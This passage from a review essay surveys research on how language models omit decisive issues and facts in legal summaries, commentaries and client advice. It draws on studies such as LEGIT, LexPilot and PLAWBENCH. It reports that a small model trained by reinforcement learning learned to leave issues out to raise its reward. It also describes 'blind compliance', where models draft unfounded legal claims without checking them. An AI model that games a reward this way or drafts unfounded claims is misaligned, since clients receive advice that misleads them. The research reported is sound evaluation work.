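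Second- and third-year law students read an opinion and then five summaries of it, without knowing where each came from. Two were by the models, one was the official syllabus, and the other two came from Westlaw, a commercial legal database, and Oyez, a free website about the Court. The students ranked the summaries from 1 to 5 on whether they contained all the relevant information, whether they left out irrelevant information, how clear they were, and whether they read like the work of an experienced lawyer. They also counted factual errors.

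GPT-4 Turbo most often came out ahead, especially on clarity. The official syllabuses did no better than the further-trained Mistral on any of the four rankings, but they were more accurate. The students found at least one factual error in about 20% of Mistral's summaries. GPT-4 Turbo was about as accurate as the syllabuses. Westlaw's summaries, which lawyers pay for, ranked below average on completeness, clarity and style.

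Law students preferred summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, a model now about three years old, to the Court's own syllabuses. The sample was small, with 57 readings of 33 cases. The students also ranked the model's summaries higher for completeness, which is odd because those summaries averaged 321 words and the syllabuses averaged 750. The syllabuses may contain a lot that students consider unimportant, or a clear summary may feel complete. The students ranked the summaries but didn't list what each one left out, so the results don't show which explanation is right.

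Automatic scores put the two models in the opposite order. ROUGE-2, a common measure, counts the two-word sequences that a summary shares with a reference text, here the syllabus. The further-trained Mistral scored 23.0 and GPT-4 Turbo 19.2. Mistral had learned to write like a syllabus, which raised its score. The various ROUGE scores correlated with the students' rankings for completeness at about 0.55, but hardly at all with their rankings for clarity. An LLM judge did no better on completeness, with correlations between 0.26 and 0.51 depending on the instructions.

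Heddaya and colleagues examined the factual errors but did not classify the omissions. However, GPT-4 Turbo made one of the errors by dropping a qualification. In a 1974 case about the American flag, the Court assumed for the sake of argument that the state had a valid interest in preserving the flag as a symbol, and held that the law was still unconstitutional as applied to the defendant. The summary reported that the Court had rejected the state's interest. A lawyer who relied on it would think the Court had decided whether that interest was valid, a question the Court deliberately left open.

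The lengths of these summaries also complicate the findings about case files. Longer opinions tend to have longer syllabuses, with a correlation of 0.68, but the correlation was only 0.09 for GPT-4 Turbo's summaries, 0.09 for Oyez's and 0.03 for Westlaw's. Human writers who work to a fixed format give a complicated case about as much space as a simple one, just as GPT-4 Turbo does.

### A commentary on a whole area of law

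Lawyers in German-speaking countries rely on commentaries, which go through a law article by article and explain how the courts have interpreted it. A commentary condenses hundreds of decisions, so it can leave out a whole line of cases. In *Professor GPT*, Engel and Kruse (2024) had GPT-4o write a commentary on freedom of assembly under Article 11 of the European Convention on Human Rights. They added versions by Gemini 2.5 Flash and Kimi K2 in *LLM as a Law Professor* (2025).

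The database of the European Court of Human Rights listed 1,198 decisions under Article 11, which protects freedom of assembly and association. The researchers removed those that dealt only with association or with neither right, leaving 691. A model read each decision and answered 17 questions written by Engel and Kruse, including whether Article 11 protected what the person was doing, whether the state had interfered, and whether the interference served each of seven permitted aims. The model also noted the numbers of the paragraphs where the Court had discussed each question, if it had.

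A program then gathered the paragraphs on each question from all the decisions, and the model summarised them. Each summary gave the general rule first and then the situations in which the Court had or hadn't applied it, with a reference for every statement. GPT-4o could not handle all this text at once, so it worked in batches of up to 100 decisions and needed several more passes to make the results consistent and remove repetition. The two newer models could read all the text on a question at once.

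The model-written commentaries cite far more decisions than the human-written ones. The 2024 version cites 572, or 83% of the 691 decisions. The Court's own Guide to Article 11 cites 118, and four published books cite between 21 and 134. But the number of decisions cited is a poor measure of coverage. If forty judgments apply the same rule, a lawyer needs the rule and perhaps the leading judgment. The Guide avoided redundant citations much better than the models did, as one would expect from authors who choose the important cases.

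Claude Sonnet 4, rather than human experts, rated the three commentaries and the Guide from 1 to 5 on various qualities. Engel and Kruse argue that using human experts would defeat the purpose, since producing a commentary cost less than $50. All four texts received similar marks for content, with GPT-4o's the lowest. These ratings are weak evidence of completeness because one of the prompts told Claude that more sections and details meant better completeness. That favours a longer text whether or not it includes the important points, and the 2024 commentary was nearly seven times as long as the Guide.

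A second test measured whether a commentary helped Claude predict how courts had decided real cases. On 18 cases from the European Court, Claude was right up to 88% of the time, but no commentary improved its results, probably because it had memorized the decisions in training. On 27 German cases about a similar right, every commentary helped, and the models' commentaries helped more than the Guide. Even then, Claude was right at most 54% of the time, while always predicting that the state had violated the right would have scored about 67%. The test may show that a commentary is useful, but it can't show which points the commentary leaves out.

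Engel and Kruse decided most of the commentary's themes in advance, because their 17 questions became its main headings. This protects rare topics. The Court discusses the prevention of disorder much more often than the protection of morals, but each has its own question and section. Engel and Kruse report that the GPT-4o version also has subtopics that the Guide lacks, which they see as a sign of innovation. They did not list themes that the Guide covers and the models missed.

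By design, Engel and Kruse's commentary, *European Convention on Human Rights Art. 11*, leaves out academic writing and freedom of association, the other half of Article 11. The GPT-4o version is also up to date only to 31 May 2024, according to the website where it was published.

In their final prompt, Engel and Kruse quote a rejected draft on what counts as an interference with freedom of assembly. The model had defined it as any official action that restricts the right, such as a ban, a dispersal or an arrest, and added a long string of references. The draft did not explain when the Court had found no interference, so a lawyer could not tell where the limits of the rule lay. Engel and Kruse explicitly request those limits in the final prompt, but they did not measure how often the finished text includes them.

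### Testimony from a trial

Commentaries and syllabuses deal with what courts have decided, but before a judge decides a case, someone has to work out what the witnesses said. *Judging AI* (Rodriguez, 2025) describes trying this with AI after a trial about a Texas election law. Rodriguez, the federal judge in the case, had heard or received testimony from about 80 witnesses, and the transcripts ran to more than 5,000 pages. Merlin, a search tool that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, retrieved relevant passages and summarised them with citations.

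Rodriguez compared Merlin's summary of how curbside voting works with an intern's. Curbside voting is for people who cannot safely enter a polling place. Merlin's summary took seconds and was broader, drawing on several witnesses to explain who was eligible, how election workers were trained, and how curbside voting differed from drive-through voting. Rodriguez had given the intern a narrower task, which was to summarize one witness's testimony on one day.

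But the intern's summary contains two facts that Merlin's lacks. Anyone helping the voter must sign an oath under the new law, and the process can take 45 minutes or more. Both could matter in a lawsuit about whether the law made voting harder, and the oath was part of the law that the plaintiffs were challenging. Merlin's summary could leave a reader thinking that curbside voting was routine. Rodriguez found the intern's version "a bit more focused" and said it would have been more useful for copying into an opinion. Merlin's summary was a good starting point for finding evidence, and its links made it easy to look up missing detail.

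This comparison covers one pair of summaries, and Merlin's came from a simple prompt. Rodriguez gave Merlin a harder test by asking it to draft the court's findings on the part of the law that restricted paid canvassing in the presence of a postal ballot. He had already published his own decision on the question, but he kept it out of Merlin's files. Merlin first produced 1,685 summaries covering all the uploaded documents, then wrote 12 pages from them.

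Only two or three pages of the draft were relevant. It also discussed other parts of the law, and even parties who had left the case. It was vague on the main question, which was whether the restriction had discouraged political speech. It reported that one organisation had expressed "concerns about potential accusations" over its outreach to voters, but left out which activities these were and whether the organisation had changed them. Without those facts, a judge could not decide whether the organisation had a right to sue.

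Rodriguez then wrote a much more detailed prompt, naming the parties, setting out five headings, and asking for specific testimony about confusion over the law and its effects on the plaintiffs' work. The new draft was impressive. It accurately reported that one group had cancelled candidate forums and another had stopped its trips to the polls. It also included a state official's admission that he would need to do more research to know whether a meal or a gift bag counted as payment to a canvasser.

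All of this had been in the record when Merlin wrote the first draft. But Rodriguez knew what to ask for because he had tried the case and written the decision. In the new prompt, he also asked only for examples of difficulty and harm, which did little to elicit evidence that the law was clear or had changed nothing. A judge using such a draft for a real decision would also need to ask for the other side's evidence.

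### Which points disappear, and whether newer models keep more

The models in these studies were good at keeping what a file repeats or states in one place, such as who sued whom, when, and before which judge. They often left out details that appear only once or late in the record, such as the terms of a settlement. The checklist scores are solid evidence for this pattern, even though there were few settlements.

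There is less evidence that summaries leave out the reasons, conditions and limits that show when a ruling applies. Gemini's account of the detained woman's case, GPT-4 Turbo's account of the flag case, and the rejected draft on interference all omitted such points. But none of the researchers counted how often this happens, and the 26-item checklist has no separate item for exceptions.

Newer models seem to leave out less, though the evidence is mixed. GPT-5, from August 2025, covered 58% of the experts' values, compared with 49% for GPT-4.1, which is four months older. Much of that gain came from longer summaries with lower precision. But on the longest files, GPT-5 was ahead by 11 points with about the same precision and only slightly more words. Claude Opus 4.1, from the same month as GPT-5, was no better than the older Claude Sonnet 4. Models have improved a great deal since August 2025,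 so today's best systems would probably do better than the percentages Dou and colleagues report.

Changing the request made a bigger difference than changing the model. Going through a file item by item raised coverage by 28 points, and with the same tool, a more detailed prompt turned Rodriguez's vague draft into a useful one. In both cases, someone who knew the field had already worked out which questions to ask.

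## How the decisive issue or fact goes missing in legal advice

Suppose the florist had never read about the bakery's case and had asked a chatbot whether six months' notice by email was enough to end the lease. No source text lists the points the answer should contain, so the chatbot has to identify which questions decide the matter. It might miss the question of whether unpaid rent affects the right to leave. Or it might identify that question but have no information about the £300, because the florist doesn't mention it and the chatbot doesn't prompt for it.

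Researchers usually study missed issues and missing facts separately, giving a model all the facts in the first case and withholding some in the second. In practice the two failures are connected, because when a model overlooks an issue, nothing prompts it to request the facts relevant to it.

### Turning judgments into trees of issues

A judgment can supply the list of issues that a grader needs, because the court works through the parties' arguments and rules on them. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, Lee, On and colleagues (2025) used this to build LEGIT, a collection of 24,406 civil and administrative judgments from Korean district courts. They left out cases where the result depended on a judge's discretion, such as claims for damages.

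A language model turned each judgment into a tree. The top level gives what the plaintiff wants and the court's final order. The issues that decide the claim come next, each with the smaller issues that decide it listed underneath. Every issue has a party's argument and the court's conclusion. The researchers corrected the trees for the 300 test cases by hand.

In the bakery's case, the landlord's claim for five years' rent would be at the top. The question below it would be whether the lease had ended, and three more would be below that: whether the notice was long enough, whether notice by email counted, and whether the bakery owed rent on the leaving date.

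The model under test sees the facts and the claim, but not the tree. Its prompt tells it to predict the final order and to examine possible arguments, defences and counterarguments thoroughly. An LLM judge then checks whether the answer raises each issue and reaches the court's conclusion on it. With N issues below the top of the tree, the score out of 10 is:

score = 5 if the final order is right + 2 × (issues covered / N) + 3 × (issues covered and correct / N)

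The bakery's tree has four issues below the top, so each is worth 0.5 points for coverage and 0.75 for correctness. An answer that gets everything else right but never mentions rent scores 5 + 1.5 + 2.25 = 8.75. The same reasoning applied to the florist gives the wrong final order and the wrong conclusion on whether the lease ended, so it scores 0 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 3. The omission lowers the score by 1.25 points for the bakery and 7 for the florist, so a high score on one case does not guarantee that the reasoning is safe to use in the next.

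### An insurance claim and its three conditions

In one LEGIT case, a beneficiary sued an insurance company after a death. The company had to pay only if the death was an accident, meaning that it was sudden, fortuitous (happening by chance) and external. Death from choking would be external, but death from an existing medical condition would not. The deceased had fainted after drinking several times before, which pointed to an existing condition, and the court dismissed the claim.

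Lee and colleagues describe two models that made errors on this case. OpenAI's o3 relied on a paramedic's report and concluded that the person had choked. EXAONE 3.5 7.8B, a small Korean model, never listed the three conditions, so its analysis was largely irrelevant.

Despite its error, o3's answer shows that the claim depends on the cause of death, so a reader might object that the medical history suggests a different cause. EXAONE's answer omits the requirement that the cause be external, so a reader may think the medical history is unimportant.

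A model can also reach the right conclusion on an issue without most of the conditions for it. In another case, a company in debt had settled with one creditor in a way that left less for the others. Korean law lets another creditor ask the court to cancel such a deal, and the tree for this case had three conditions. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified all three. The larger EXAONE 3.5 32B also concluded that the deal was open to cancellation, but it mentioned only one of them. A creditor whose case met that condition and failed another would get the wrong answer from the same reasoning. (Both models got the final order wrong for a separate reason.)

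### How a missed issue affects the conclusion

The best of twelve models, GPT-4.1, scored 5.71 out of 10. The lawyers in the study graded answers but didn't attempt the cases, so the score doesn't show whether a lawyer would have done better. In some blind tests, law professors have preferred AI answers to their colleagues'.

Coverage fell quickly further down the tree, with models often finding the broad issues but missing the detailed ones, where a case may depend on a single fact. These misses then affected the issues above. When a model raised an issue but none of its sub-issues, it was much less likely to reach the court's conclusion than when it raised some and got all of those right. Going from under 20% of the sub-issues to 20–40% helped about as much as going from there to nearly all of them.

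Getting a sub-issue wrong was linked even more strongly to a wrong conclusion than missing it was. But a difficult case could cause a model both to miss sub-issues and to reach the wrong conclusion, so difficulty may explain part of these correlations.

The coverage scores are probably too high, because Gemini 2.0 Flash, which graded the main results, often credited issues that licensed lawyers thought were missing. It mistook similar legal concepts for the right ones, even though the LLM judge had instructions to be very strict about legal terms and the lawyers had instructions to be generous about coverage. It rarely failed to credit an issue that the lawyers thought an answer had covered. The lawyers worked in two groups that graded the same answers to 44 cases. Agreement between the groups was 0.87, where 1 is full agreement, compared with 0.62 to 0.74 between the lawyers and the GPT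 and Gemini judges.

### Newer models and lists of common issues

LEGIT's models date from 2025 or earlier. In *LexIssue*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested some newer models on 430 Chinese civil cases. Legal experts had identified 1,303 disputed issues, about three per case. The models read the claim and the defence and listed the issues in dispute, and an LLM judge matched their lists to the experts'.

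Gemini 3 Flash had the highest F1, a combined measure of precision and coverage, at 0.701. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.583 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.542. Two models built for legal work scored lowest, at 0.417 and 0.389, although both are small. F1 also falls when a model lists extra issues, so these scores aren't the share of issues found.

Giving advice is probably harder than this test. The models saw both sides' arguments, whereas a client usually gives only their own side. The models also worked from claims and defences that GPT-4o had reconstructed from the judges' accounts of what the parties argued. Judges write those accounts knowing which arguments mattered, so the original claims and defences were probably messier.

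Xie and colleagues tried two ways to improve the models' results. Adding definitions and step-by-step instructions for reasoning through a lawsuit lowered F1 for all eight models, with GPT-5.2 falling to 0.475. Giving the models five issues that often arise in the same kind of dispute raised F1 for all eight, with GPT-5.2 reaching 0.634 and Gemini 3 Flash 0.715. A program picked the five issues from a list of 441 that legal experts had compiled.

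*PLAWBENCH*, by Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), reports a related pattern on a Chinese test with 850 questions and about 12,500 grading points written by legal experts. Most of the questions describe a dispute and ask for an analysis. The models were good at restating facts given in the question but much worse at supplying the relevant law, which was not given. GPT-5.2 earned 88% of the points for stating the relevant facts, 60% for reasoning, and 49% for citing the right statutes. The best score for statutes was 54%, by Claude Opus 4.5.

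In one of the paper's examples, a couple divorced on paper, kept living together, and later argued over lottery winnings. The answer correctly said that each owned half, and it received full marks for that conclusion. But it left out why they had divorced, the statute on dividing shared property, and whether a receipt in the case rested on a serious misunderstanding. The answer scored 49 out of 80 when graded with the experts' grading points and 76.5 when graded without them.

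### Why training for correctness can reduce coverage

Lee and colleagues also tested two ways to improve the LEGIT score of Gemma 3 4B, a small model that scored 4.02 without either.

The first was retrieval, searching for relevant statutes and precedents and adding them to the question. It raised the score by about 0.4 points, with gains in the final order, issue coverage and issue correctness. The improvement is surprising because one of the two search methods found only about 4% of the right citations in its top ten results. The researchers suggest that seeing any legal text may lead a model to reason in a more legal way, but they didn't test this. When they gave three models the citations from the actual judgments, scores rose by 0.6 to 1.3 points.

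The other method was reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each case, an LLM judge scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Using the LEGIT score as the reward raised the small model's score to 4.77, close to the 4.82 of a model from the same family almost seven times its size. The trained model got more final orders and issues right, but it covered fewer issues than before.

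The model leaves out issues even though the reward gives points for every issue covered and takes none away for a wrong conclusion. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the way a wrong conclusion on a small issue tends to lead to wrong conclusions on the larger issues above it. Suppose a case has four issues below the top, and the model has a one-in-three chance of being right about one of them. Raising that issue earns 0.5 points for coverage and, on average, another 0.25 for correctness. Getting the final order right is worth 5 points. If raising the issue makes the right order more than 15 percentage points less likely, the model loses more on average than the 0.75 points it gains, so it scores higher by leaving the issue out.

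A client would usually want the opposite. A lawyer who isn't sure whether unpaid rent matters can say so and tell the florist to check the lease. That advice could save £120,000 even if the lawyer's guess is wrong. The LEGIT reward gives it only the coverage points, and a reward based only on the final order would give it nothing.

This result comes from one training run on one small model, and the explanation is plausible but untested. A larger model would get more of the doubtful issues right, so it would gain less by avoiding them. When Lee and colleagues rewarded only the final order, the score rose to just 4.31 and the model got fewer final orders right than the one trained on the full score, so the result doesn't mean developers should do that. They suggest combining reinforcement learning with retrieval, which might restore some of the lost coverage, but they didn't try it.

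### Facts that the client leaves out

Even a model that finds every legal issue needs the facts to decide them, and people without legal training often don't know which facts matter. *LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 16 undergraduates, half of them law students. They read the claims and facts of a real Chinese civil case for two minutes, then wrote from memory to an imaginary legal assistant as if they were the plaintiff.

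Each of the 50 cases depended on two disputed points, and legal experts had identified the key detail for each point. Law students included 86.6% of these details in their messages, while students without legal training included 68.1%, although their messages were nearly as long. Law students left out at least one of the two details in 21% of their messages, and the other students did so in 44%.

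Real clients might leave out fewer key details than these students, because they know their own story and don't have to remember it from a two-minute reading. But they might leave out more if they are upset, or embarrassed about a fact that hurts their case. Even the law students left out a key detail in about one message in five, though with only eight people in each group, the exact percentages matter less than the gap between them.

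Zhang and colleagues then gave the incomplete messages to three models. Another model sorted the answers into four types.

| What the answer did | GPT-5.4 | GLM-5 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said that the information was insufficient | 7.3% | 5.8% | 4.2% |
| Gave general advice for different possibilities | 31.7% | 34.7% | 27.4% |
| Gave general advice that ignored the missing detail | 19.7% | 25.1% | 32.0% |
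| Predicted the result | 41.3% | 34.4% | 36.3% |

The low figures in the first row understate how well the models did, because advice that covers different possibilities can also be a good response. In one example, a worker wanted unpaid wages but hadn't made clear whether a boss or a foreman was the employer. Gemini 3.1 Pro explained who would have to pay in each case, so the worker could learn which fact mattered without being asked. When the first two rows are combined, the three models in the table responded reasonably to between 32% and 41% of the incomplete messages. In the rest, around 60% or more, the client would get no warning.

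In another example, a farmer took a sheep from a woman named Chen after her sheep had eaten the farmer's crops. The police mediated, and the two signed a document. A few days later, Chen took 500 bundles of cornstalks from the farmer's field and said they were hers. The farmer asked whether a claim for their value, 4,500 yuan, would succeed. Kimi K2.5 answered yes and gave instructions for filing the case. Its response included no question about the document's terms, which might have given Chen the cornstalks. The farmer had mentioned the document, so the only missing step was recognising that its terms could decide the case.

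### Asking before answering

A user or developer could tell the model to ask for missing facts before answering. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 432 Chinese judgments. For each judgment, they prepared a complete conversation between a client and a lawyer, and an incomplete one without the decisive facts. They prompted the model to compare the client's story with the legal requirements for that kind of claim. The model was to predict the result if the story was sufficient, and otherwise to ask one question and explain why the answer mattered. Another model played the client and answered from the facts of the case.

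The models predicted whether the court had supported, partly supported or dismissed each claim. The score is 1 if every prediction is right and 0 if the predictions are no better than chance. Confusing a supported claim with a dismissed one counts four times as much as confusing either with a partly supported one. The table gives the scores of three of the ten models.

| Information behind the prediction | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
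|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete story, no questions | 0.431 | 0.428 | 0.357 |
| Incomplete story, up to three rounds of questions | 0.518 | 0.479 | 0.428 |
| Complete story | 0.646 | 0.623 | 0.592 |

Asking questions helped eight of the ten models, but on average it recovered only about a quarter of what they had lost. Their scores were still 23.84% lower than with the complete story.

One reason is that the models often asked about the wrong thing. When the prompt required a question, the best model, Claude Opus 5, failed to produce a usable question about the missing fact in either of its two attempts in 26% of cases. Models were better at asking who was responsible or who owned something than at asking about sums of money, perhaps because the relevant figures were scattered through the story. If the landlord problem follows the same pattern, a chatbot might ask the florist who signed the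 lease but not about the £300.

The researchers also built conversations in which the questions deliberately asked about the key facts or missed them. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.557 when the questions asked about the key facts and 0.386 when they missed them. The lower score is worse than with no questions, and the other two models in the table showed the same pattern. A client who has answered three questions that missed the key facts may well trust the advice more, even though the questions have made it less accurate.

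The prompt also made models ask when they didn't need to. Claude Opus 5 recognised 84% of the incomplete stories, but it also treated 39% of the complete ones as incomplete. Across the ten models, this error rate ranged from 38% to 52%. Zhang and colleagues accept these unnecessary questions because a premature answer can do more harm. That seems right for a single legal problem, but people who are asked needless questions every time may start to ignore them, including any that matter.

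The simulated client was also unusually helpful. Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.518 to 0.478 when the client gave a vague reply to the first relevant question, and to 0.450 when the client gave a wrong or incomplete answer and corrected it in the next reply. *DLawBench* (2026), another test based on legal consultations, reports that models do worse when clients most need professional guidance. It also found that models may accept a client's account, or even a client's misunderstanding of the law, and base a professional-sounding conclusion on it.

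### Errors in advice to the public

Shi and colleagues wrote the 60 public consultations in *PLAWBENCH* with such misunderstandings in mind. Clients often say that someone "defrauded" them, for example, when the facts don't meet the legal definition of fraud. The researchers made the consultations vague or emotional and deliberately left out facts. Each grading point concerns an essential fact that the model has to ask about.

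The scores are higher than *LexPilot* would suggest. GPT-5.2 earned 80% of the points, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, which was about 16 months older. This is good evidence that newer models are better at finding the gaps in a client's story. But the prompts were specific to each task, so the scores measure what models can do when someone asks for this kind of work. In the sheep case and similar cases, the models had only the client's message.

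The researchers examined low-scoring answers from six models and found fluent text that failed to connect events with their legal consequences. Some models lost track of the order of events in a rambling story, and some asked follow-up questions that drifted from the central issue. All six had trouble with evidence, such as failing to ask for the specific kind that would prove a claim. The florist might get a clear explanation of notice periods but no suggestion to find the rent receipts.

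Shi and colleagues found a related problem in drafting tasks, which they call "blind compliance". When asked to write a claim, models sometimes did so for a client who had no right to sue, or addressed it to the wrong court. The client assumed the claim was possible, and the models didn't check. A client can't easily spot the mistake, because the document may be well written and follow the instructions exactly.

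Other evidence shows that a document can contain most of the key points and still be unreliable. In *Pub-LawBench*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) had models draft statements of fact, legal reasoning, defences and judgments from case material. GPT-4o listed the key points in a reference document and checked how many each draft included. On average, Gemini 3's drafts included 85% of them and GPT-5.2's included 84%. Both figures are far above the coverage in the summaries of whole lawsuits, but the material and tasks were too different for a close comparison.

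One result suggests that this measure is too easy to satisfy. The very small Qwen2.5-3B covered 81% of the key points, while the much larger DeepSeek-V3 covered 65%. But on the benchmark's tests of accuracy and similarity to reference answers, the small model scored 45 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 72. Zheng and colleagues also found that the drafts scored lower on logical consistency than on coverage. They think models often include the right keywords without sound reasoning to connect them. A draft for the florist could mention notice, email and rent arrears without stating that the arrears prevent the lease from ending.

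Asking a model to reason step by step didn't reliably fix this. It raised three models' scores by 16 to 43 percentage points on a test based on Chinese criminal cases, but lowered their scores by 1 to 7 points on a test of choosing the correct holding of a US case. Zheng and colleagues warn that the steps can make a legally unsound argument look valid.

In one example, a person caused damage while intervening in an emergency, and the question was whether they had to pay for it. The reference answer was that the person was not liable unless grossly negligent. GPT-5.2 reasoned step by step, compared the value of life with the value of property, and concluded that the person was not liable. It used a different legal rule and left out the exception for gross negligence. Its answer would be right for someone who had been careful, but would lead someone who had been grossly negligent to wrongly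 expect to pay nothing.

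## How lawyers and law professors grade AI answers

Graders who work from a list of issues or facts often find that AI answers leave some out. But law professors who compare AI answers with their colleagues' answers without such a list usually prefer the AI's. In two professional exams, expert graders gave AI answers very low marks. These judgements can all be right, because the graders looked at different kinds of work and compared it with different things.

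### A blind test with contracts professors

The most favourable evidence comes from Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026), in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*. Sixteen professors from 14 US law schools took part, all of whom taught first-year contract law from the same casebook, a collection of judgments and notes for students. Each wrote eight questions of the kind students ask after class, and the researchers chose 40, with ten each about particular cases or statutes, legal concepts, invented facts, and the reasons for a rule. One was whether an offer expires when the other side makes a counteroffer. In another, someone promises $10,000 to the winner of a swimming race to Alcatraz, then withdraws the promise through a bullhorn when the swimmers are halfway there.

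Each professor answered ten questions that other professors had written. They were asked to spend no more than three minutes on each and to avoid research if they could. Two AI systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered all 40 questions. NotebookLM is a Google tool that runs largely on the same model but could also search the casebook. The professors then read pairs of anonymous answers, never including their own, and chose the one they would rather give to a student, with no ties allowed. They made 2,918 choices, some of them between two AI answers.

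Gemini's answers won 75.9% of their comparisons with professors' answers, and NotebookLM's won 74.8%. All 16 professors preferred the AI answers overall, choosing them at least 56% of the time. Individual professors' answers won between 3% and 51% of their comparisons with AI. Gemini won about as often on questions about invented facts (74%) as on those about cases and statutes (77%).

The professors could also flag an answer as likely to harm a student's learning. On average, 3.5% of the professors who saw an AI answer flagged it, compared with 12.1% for an answer by a colleague. Individual professors' answers were flagged at rates from 1% to almost 40%, so the professor with the lowest rate did better than either AI system.

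This is strong evidence that AI gives good short answers to common questions about contract law. Only 16 of the 60 invited professors took part, and top law schools were overrepresented, but the preference was so consistent that a different group would probably have shared it. The professors worked quickly and might have written better answers with an hour to research them, though students who ask a question after class don't usually get that much of a professor's time. A few professors had to answer questions on subjects they didn't teach or had to look up. Excluding those answers, 14 of 153, hardly changed the results.

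### Length, style and completeness

AI systems often write at length, which could have given them an unfair advantage. Salinas and colleagues therefore told both systems to write 50 to 108 words, ideally about 90, or up to 155 if the question needed it. They took these limits from sample answers the professors had submitted with their questions. They also made the formatting more uniform.

These limits kept the AI answers to a normal length but did not make the two answers in each pair equally long, and the longer one still tended to win. The researchers built a statistical model that predicted the winner from seven features of the text, including length, readability, confidence of tone and references to legal authority. Length was the strongest predictor. If two answers differed only in length, by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation, here on a logarithmic scale), the longer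 one would win about 65% of the time. Answers that scored as easier to read were somewhat more likely to lose.

The AI answers won more often than the seven features predicted. The professors grading them may have preferred the content of these answers, or some quality of the writing that the features don't capture. The effect of length is also hard to interpret, since a longer answer has room for more key points. A professor with three minutes to write may have left out an exception that the AI included, in which case the graders preferred the longer answer partly because it covered more.

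The study can't settle this because the professors did not grade the answers for completeness. Their instructions mentioned clarity, doctrinal accuracy and usefulness for teaching, and said the professors were to use their overall judgement. Nobody listed the points each answer should contain. The researchers later compared nine more AI systems using an LLM judge, whose prompt did mention completeness. All nine beat the professors on average, and Claude Opus 4.7 came first.

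Suppose one of the questions had been how the florist could leave the lease early. A professor's answer mentions six months' notice, and an AI answer adds that the notice can be sent by email. The judge has to choose one and probably chooses the AI answer, although neither mentions rent, which is the deciding point. An AI system could win every comparison this way without ever identifying the point that decides the case.

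Professors could flag both answers in a comparison as harmful, which is a partial safeguard. The low rate for AI answers suggests that they rarely contained an error or omission that a professor noticed and thought serious. But flagging was optional, and in trial runs each comparison took only about 45 seconds. Professors were also judging whether an answer would harm learning. Missing an exception may do less harm to a student, who may be corrected in the next class, than to the florist, who may first learn of it from the landlord's lawyer.

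Salinas and colleagues argue that the professors were applying a shared professional standard, because they agreed with each other more often than the minimum arithmetically possible given their overall preference for AI. A more demanding baseline is chance agreement, which would be about 63% of pairs for two judges who each picked Gemini 76% of the time, independently of each other. The professors agreed on about 65% of pairs for questions about concepts and invented facts, 68% for cases and statutes, and 77% for policy. So the evidence for a shared standard is clear for policy questions and weak for most of the others.

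Law professors also disagree when grading. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal writing, cites a study in which 17 US law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The agreement between one professor's grades and the others' was 0.58, where 1 is full agreement. A list of required points can make grading more consistent.

### What "incomplete" meant in an earlier test

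A grader can also mark each answer on its own, but what the mark means depends on how the grader treats omissions. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 and three early AI research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on 202 legal questions. The three tools searched legal databases before answering, and the companies had made strong claims about how well this prevented hallucinations. They still hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions.

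The researchers sorted the responses into three categories. A response counted as a hallucination if it contained false information or cited a source that did not support it. It was accurate if it was correct and cited valid sources for its main claims. It was incomplete if the tool refused to answer, gave irrelevant information, or gave a correct answer without citing sources. One of the tools, Ask Practical Law AI, gave incomplete responses to more than 60% of the questions.

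Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as correct even when it did not fully address the question, as long as everything in it was true, so "incomplete" did not mean that an answer lacked a key point. If a tool had told the florist that the lease required six months' notice and cited the right case, its answer would probably have counted as accurate even though it did not mention rent. The same answer without the citation would have counted as incomplete.

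This choice was reasonable for a study of hallucinations, but it limits what we can learn from the results about omissions. The best tool, Lexis+ AI, was accurate on 65% of the questions. So at most 65% of its answers were both accurate and complete in the ordinary sense, and the share may have been much lower.

### Legal research with reference answers

Vals' *VLAIR* (2025) did take marks off for omissions. Vals, a US company that tests AI systems, collected 200 questions from law firms, with a reference answer and sources for each, and later discarded one because of an error. ChatGPT and three AI tools made for lawyers (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) answered the questions in July 2025. Lawyers from a US firm answered the same questions and could use any resource except generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians scored each answer without knowing who or what had written it.

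Accuracy made up 50% of the score, citation quality 40% and presentation 10%. An answer earned all three points for accuracy if it was correct and any omissions were minor and not misleading. It earned two if it reached the right conclusion but left out information from the reference answer, and one if the omissions were serious enough to make the whole answer unreliable. Errors of fact or law lowered the accuracy score in the same way.

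The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. The AI products were ahead on all three criteria. Because the graders had reference answers, this is the best evidence here against the idea that AI answers seem good only because graders overlook omissions.

The lawyers lost some marks for omissions. One question was whether the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition and consumer law, has authority over nonprofit organisations and trade associations. In general it doesn't, but it may if the organisation provides significant economic benefits to its members. All the AI products explained the exceptions and scored 80% or more. The lawyers cited the definition in the statute and one court ruling but did not explain the exceptions, and scored 18%. A trade association that relied on their answer could have wrongly concluded that the regulator had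 no power over it.

The AI products made the more basic mistake on another question, which asked whether a provision in California allows someone to cancel a deal or claim triple damages "if a sponsor sells through an unlicensed broker". The lawyers recognised that this was about selling securities, such as shares, and scored 100%. The AI products scored between 3% and 80% because they took the question to be about real estate, failed to find the right provision, or both.

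Vals suggests that the lawyers lost marks partly because they wrote shorter answers, which sometimes left out elements of the reference answer. The lawyers also received fewer zeros than the AI products. A short answer can still be better for a client if it contains the deciding point, as the short summary of the bakery case did. The accuracy score combines errors with omissions, so it doesn't show whether the lawyers left out important points or minor ones.

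The published scores may overstate how well legal AI tools perform as a group, because companies could withdraw their products before publication. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part but did not want its results made public. Vals also says that AI did better than the lawyers on 75% of the questions, by an average of 31 percentage points, and that the lawyers led by an average of 9 points on the questions where they did better. Together these figures would give AI an overall lead of about 21 points, far more than the 5 to 9 points in the main results, so the main results are safer to use.

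### Two exams with long written answers

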